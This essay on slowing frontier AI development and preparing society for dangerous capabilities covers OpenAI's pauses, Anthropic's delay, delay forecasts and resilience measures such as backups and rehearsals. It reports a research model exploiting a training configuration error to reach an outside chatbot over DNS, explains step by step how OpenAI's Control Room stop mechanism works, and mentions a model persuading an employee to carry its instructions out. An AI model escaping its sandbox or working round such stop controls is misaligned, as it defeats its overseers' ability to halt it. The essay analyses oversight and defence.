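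### OpenAI's pauses and its stop button

Companies can also delay a capability, but this lengthens warning time only if defenders already know what is coming. If a company postpones a model by six weeks and tells nobody what it can do, the danger and the warning both come six weeks later, so defenders gain only if they use the six weeks for general preparations.

OpenAI slowed down twice in 2026, mainly to improve its own safeguards. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the August slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the company's "critical" level of hacking skill. In September, a research model used a configuration error during training to contact an outside chatbot, and a second model that was monitoring it detected this. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему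 Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the first model made contact through DNS, the system that computers use to look up internet addresses.

OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Frontier training resumed without a live internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

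In November OpenAI introduced a central system for stopping research jobs, called Control Room. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, and Control Room gives it an identification number. A job that uses agents also needs an approved safety case.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the number to the software that runs the model.
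3. That software asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a person or a monitoring system has ordered a stop, Control Room refuses, and the model produces nothing more for that job.

The last step takes up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions to save time. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses all requests. This design is sensible because agents that took over a research job would still need permission to get more output from the model.

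But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only after someone decides to stop the job. A faster stop button would not have helped in June, when OpenAI's staff saw an alert and let the evaluation continue. Automatic stops remove some of that hesitation, but they interrupt harmless work when the monitor is wrong. OpenAI has published no figures on false alarms or on how often it has used the system.

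### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic said no incident had prompted the decision.

The company also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

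Outsiders can't easily check either promise. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one, and that the company had already told prospective shareholders in October about a delay of more than a month. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work. METR's staff inside the company are well placed to check whether it keeps to the rule.

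#### How six weeks can shrink to three days

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland adds that the group's model probably underestimates the delay slightly.

The estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research goes on as usual. Suppose the new model would have made that research 6% faster. If it arrives 42 days late, the company loses

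42 × 0.06 ≈ 2.5 days of research

If Anthropic had stopped all capabilities research instead, it would have lost the full 42 days. The 6% is invented, but the loss can be so small because the company gives up only the extra speed that the new model would have provided.

A company can also improve its models a great deal without a new pretraining run. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later o3. The two were about equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 149 on a general measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A company that postpones pretraining can use the time for reinforcement learning, or to find better methods for the postponed run.

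A wait that applies to every new model has a larger effect, because each generation of AI helps to build the next.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | | | 126 days later |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | |

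Lifland gives the figures for the first two milestones. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated those for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Both analyses used the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is far too short (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). He supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations separate today's models from dangerously capable ones, so waiting 14 days for each would add up to 84 days. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, while they wait.

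The forecasts behind these estimates are aggressive. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI will become better at AI research than the best human teams during 2027. The two-to-three-day estimate could also be much too low for a danger that appears only in a model with better pretraining, as Pachocki expects some new abilities to do. A six-week delay to pretraining could then postpone the danger by nearly six weeks.

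The estimate also leaves out the main purpose of the delay, which is to improve security before training produces weights that could be stolen. Six weeks of that work may be valuable even if the model's abilities arrive almost on schedule.

#### Slowing down together

A company that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals. OpenAI says its own pause hurt it competitively, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other companies met comparable standards. It has proposed shared capability limits that companies could exceed only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. It would base the limits partly on how well models predict text.

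Pre-training perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is easy to manipulate. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) suggest that a company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. This model would predict ordinary text worse than its abilities would suggest. They still think a limit on perplexity would be better than nothing.

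American companies may lose less of their lead by slowing down than they fear. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back their releases for six more months, Chinese developers would also have to wait longer for new models to learn from. But holding back a release doesn't slow progress inside the company, so it could widen the gap between the company's private and public models. The delay would help defenders only if the company told them what the private model could do.

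### Preparing for capabilities that get out anyway

Restrictions on developers tend to weaken as AI gets cheaper to build. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, which cost an estimated $4.6 million or more to train in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. The paper therefore examines how society could reduce the harm from a capability even if nobody can control who has it.

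The answers can be divided into avoidance, defence and remedy. Someone might want to attack the computers that control a town's water pumps, but may not try if the police are likely to catch them (avoidance). An attack may fail if the utility has repaired its software (defence). If it succeeds, staff who can run the pumps by hand can keep the water flowing (remedy). These measures still let people use the same AI for good purposes, whereas restricting a model's knowledge of viruses, for example, would hinder medical research as well as terrorism.

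To adapt, a society has to identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep repeating this cycle. Smoking is a discouraging precedent, since governments took decades to act against it after its harm was widely understood.

#### Early access and faster repair

Project Glasswing is the largest trial so far of giving defenders a private model before attackers have anything as good. It helped defenders find flaws much faster than volunteer maintainers could fix them, so extra help with repairs would now do more good than extra money for searching. Governments and companies could pay maintainers, or send them a tested fix along with each report.

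Better reports would also save maintainers time. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) requires a security engineer to review each flaw an automated system finds before the company reports it. Where possible, the report includes a way to reproduce the problem. OpenAI usually waits for the maintainer's consent before telling the public. This keeps the flaw from attackers but could leave users exposed for a long time if the maintainer is slow, so the policy allows the company to tell others without consent in some circumstances.

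Faster repair can cause accidents, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. A supplier can limit this risk by sending a fix to 1% of machines, watching them for an hour and then updating the rest. This delays the fix for most machines by an hour but could prevent a worldwide outage.

#### Backups, varied suppliers and rehearsals

Bernardi and colleagues recommend backup systems such as emergency power for hospitals. A backup helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the original. A second server with the same software has the same flaws, and malware can encrypt a copy of the data that stays connected to the network. An organisation can protect its data by keeping one recent copy disconnected, a protection Maersk had only by luck.

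Using several suppliers reduces common-mode failures, but how much depends on where each supplier's product is used. If a hospital runs one security program in its wards and another in its laboratories, a faulty update to either may still close the hospital, because doctors need both departments. The hospital would do better to split each department's computers evenly between the two programs, so that half of them keep working. This costs more and gives staff two products to maintain. It also protects less against an AI model that can quickly break into both programs than against a faulty update.

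Emergency exercises show whether such plans work. A water utility that switches off its control computers for an afternoon may discover that the only employee who knew how to open the valves by hand has retired. Bernardi and colleagues suggest rehearsing how to restart a power grid. But a rehearsal that assumes the phones work would not prepare anyone for an attack that also cut them off, so several industries would sometimes have to practise together.

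### When a faster response helps more than an earlier warning

For a single danger that people know about in advance, cutting response time by a day reduces exposure as much as an extra day of warning does. The two are no longer equally effective when some dangers come without warning.

Suppose a water utility needs 90 days to repair any serious flaw. In one year, attackers learn to exploit flaws in its pumps, sensors and billing system. Nobody knows about the pump flaw until the attack, but the utility gets 30 days' warning about the sensors and 100 days' warning about billing. The table compares two possible improvements, one where AI companies report the flaws they know about 30 days earlier and one where the utility cuts its repair time to 60 days.

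| | Pumps | Sensors | Billing | Total days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 90 | 60 | 0 | 150 |
| Reports come 30 days earlier | 90 | 30 | 0 | 120 |
| Response takes 30 days less | 60 | 30 | 0 | 90 |

The faster response removes 60 days of exposure, twice as many as the earlier reports do, because it also helps with the pumps, whose flaw nobody could have reported earlier.

Reporting earlier is usually easier than repairing faster, though. One company can give thousands of utilities another 30 days with a single decision, while every utility has to speed up its own repairs. Early warning also matters more when the response is hard to speed up. A factory that must replace machines to get new cryptography may need years, however much it spends.

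### What defenders can do before they know the danger

Some measures work even if nobody has identified the capability, while others need a precise description of it.

| Measure | What people need to know first |
|---|---|
| Offline training, protection of weights, backups, manual controls | Nothing about the capability |
| Stopping a research job | That the job is misbehaving |
| A waiting period before a model's use in research | That the model is more capable than earlier ones |
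| Early access for defenders | The kind of skill, such as hacking |
| Moving to new cryptography | Which family of methods is weak |
| A security fix | The exact flaw |

Evaluators inside a company can discover an unknown danger only if they happen to look for it. A waiting period before the company starts using a model gives them more time to look. If they find nothing, the waiting period ends after 14 or 90 days and the company starts using the model, even if they missed a danger.

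General measures are therefore the only protection against a capability that everyone has missed. They are also the hardest to fund, because a utility can't say which attack its spare pumps would be needed for, or whether one will ever come. Even these measures assume something about the danger. Offline training wouldn't stop a model that could persuade an employee to carry its instructions outside, and a hospital that can work on paper for three days isn't prepared for a longer outage.
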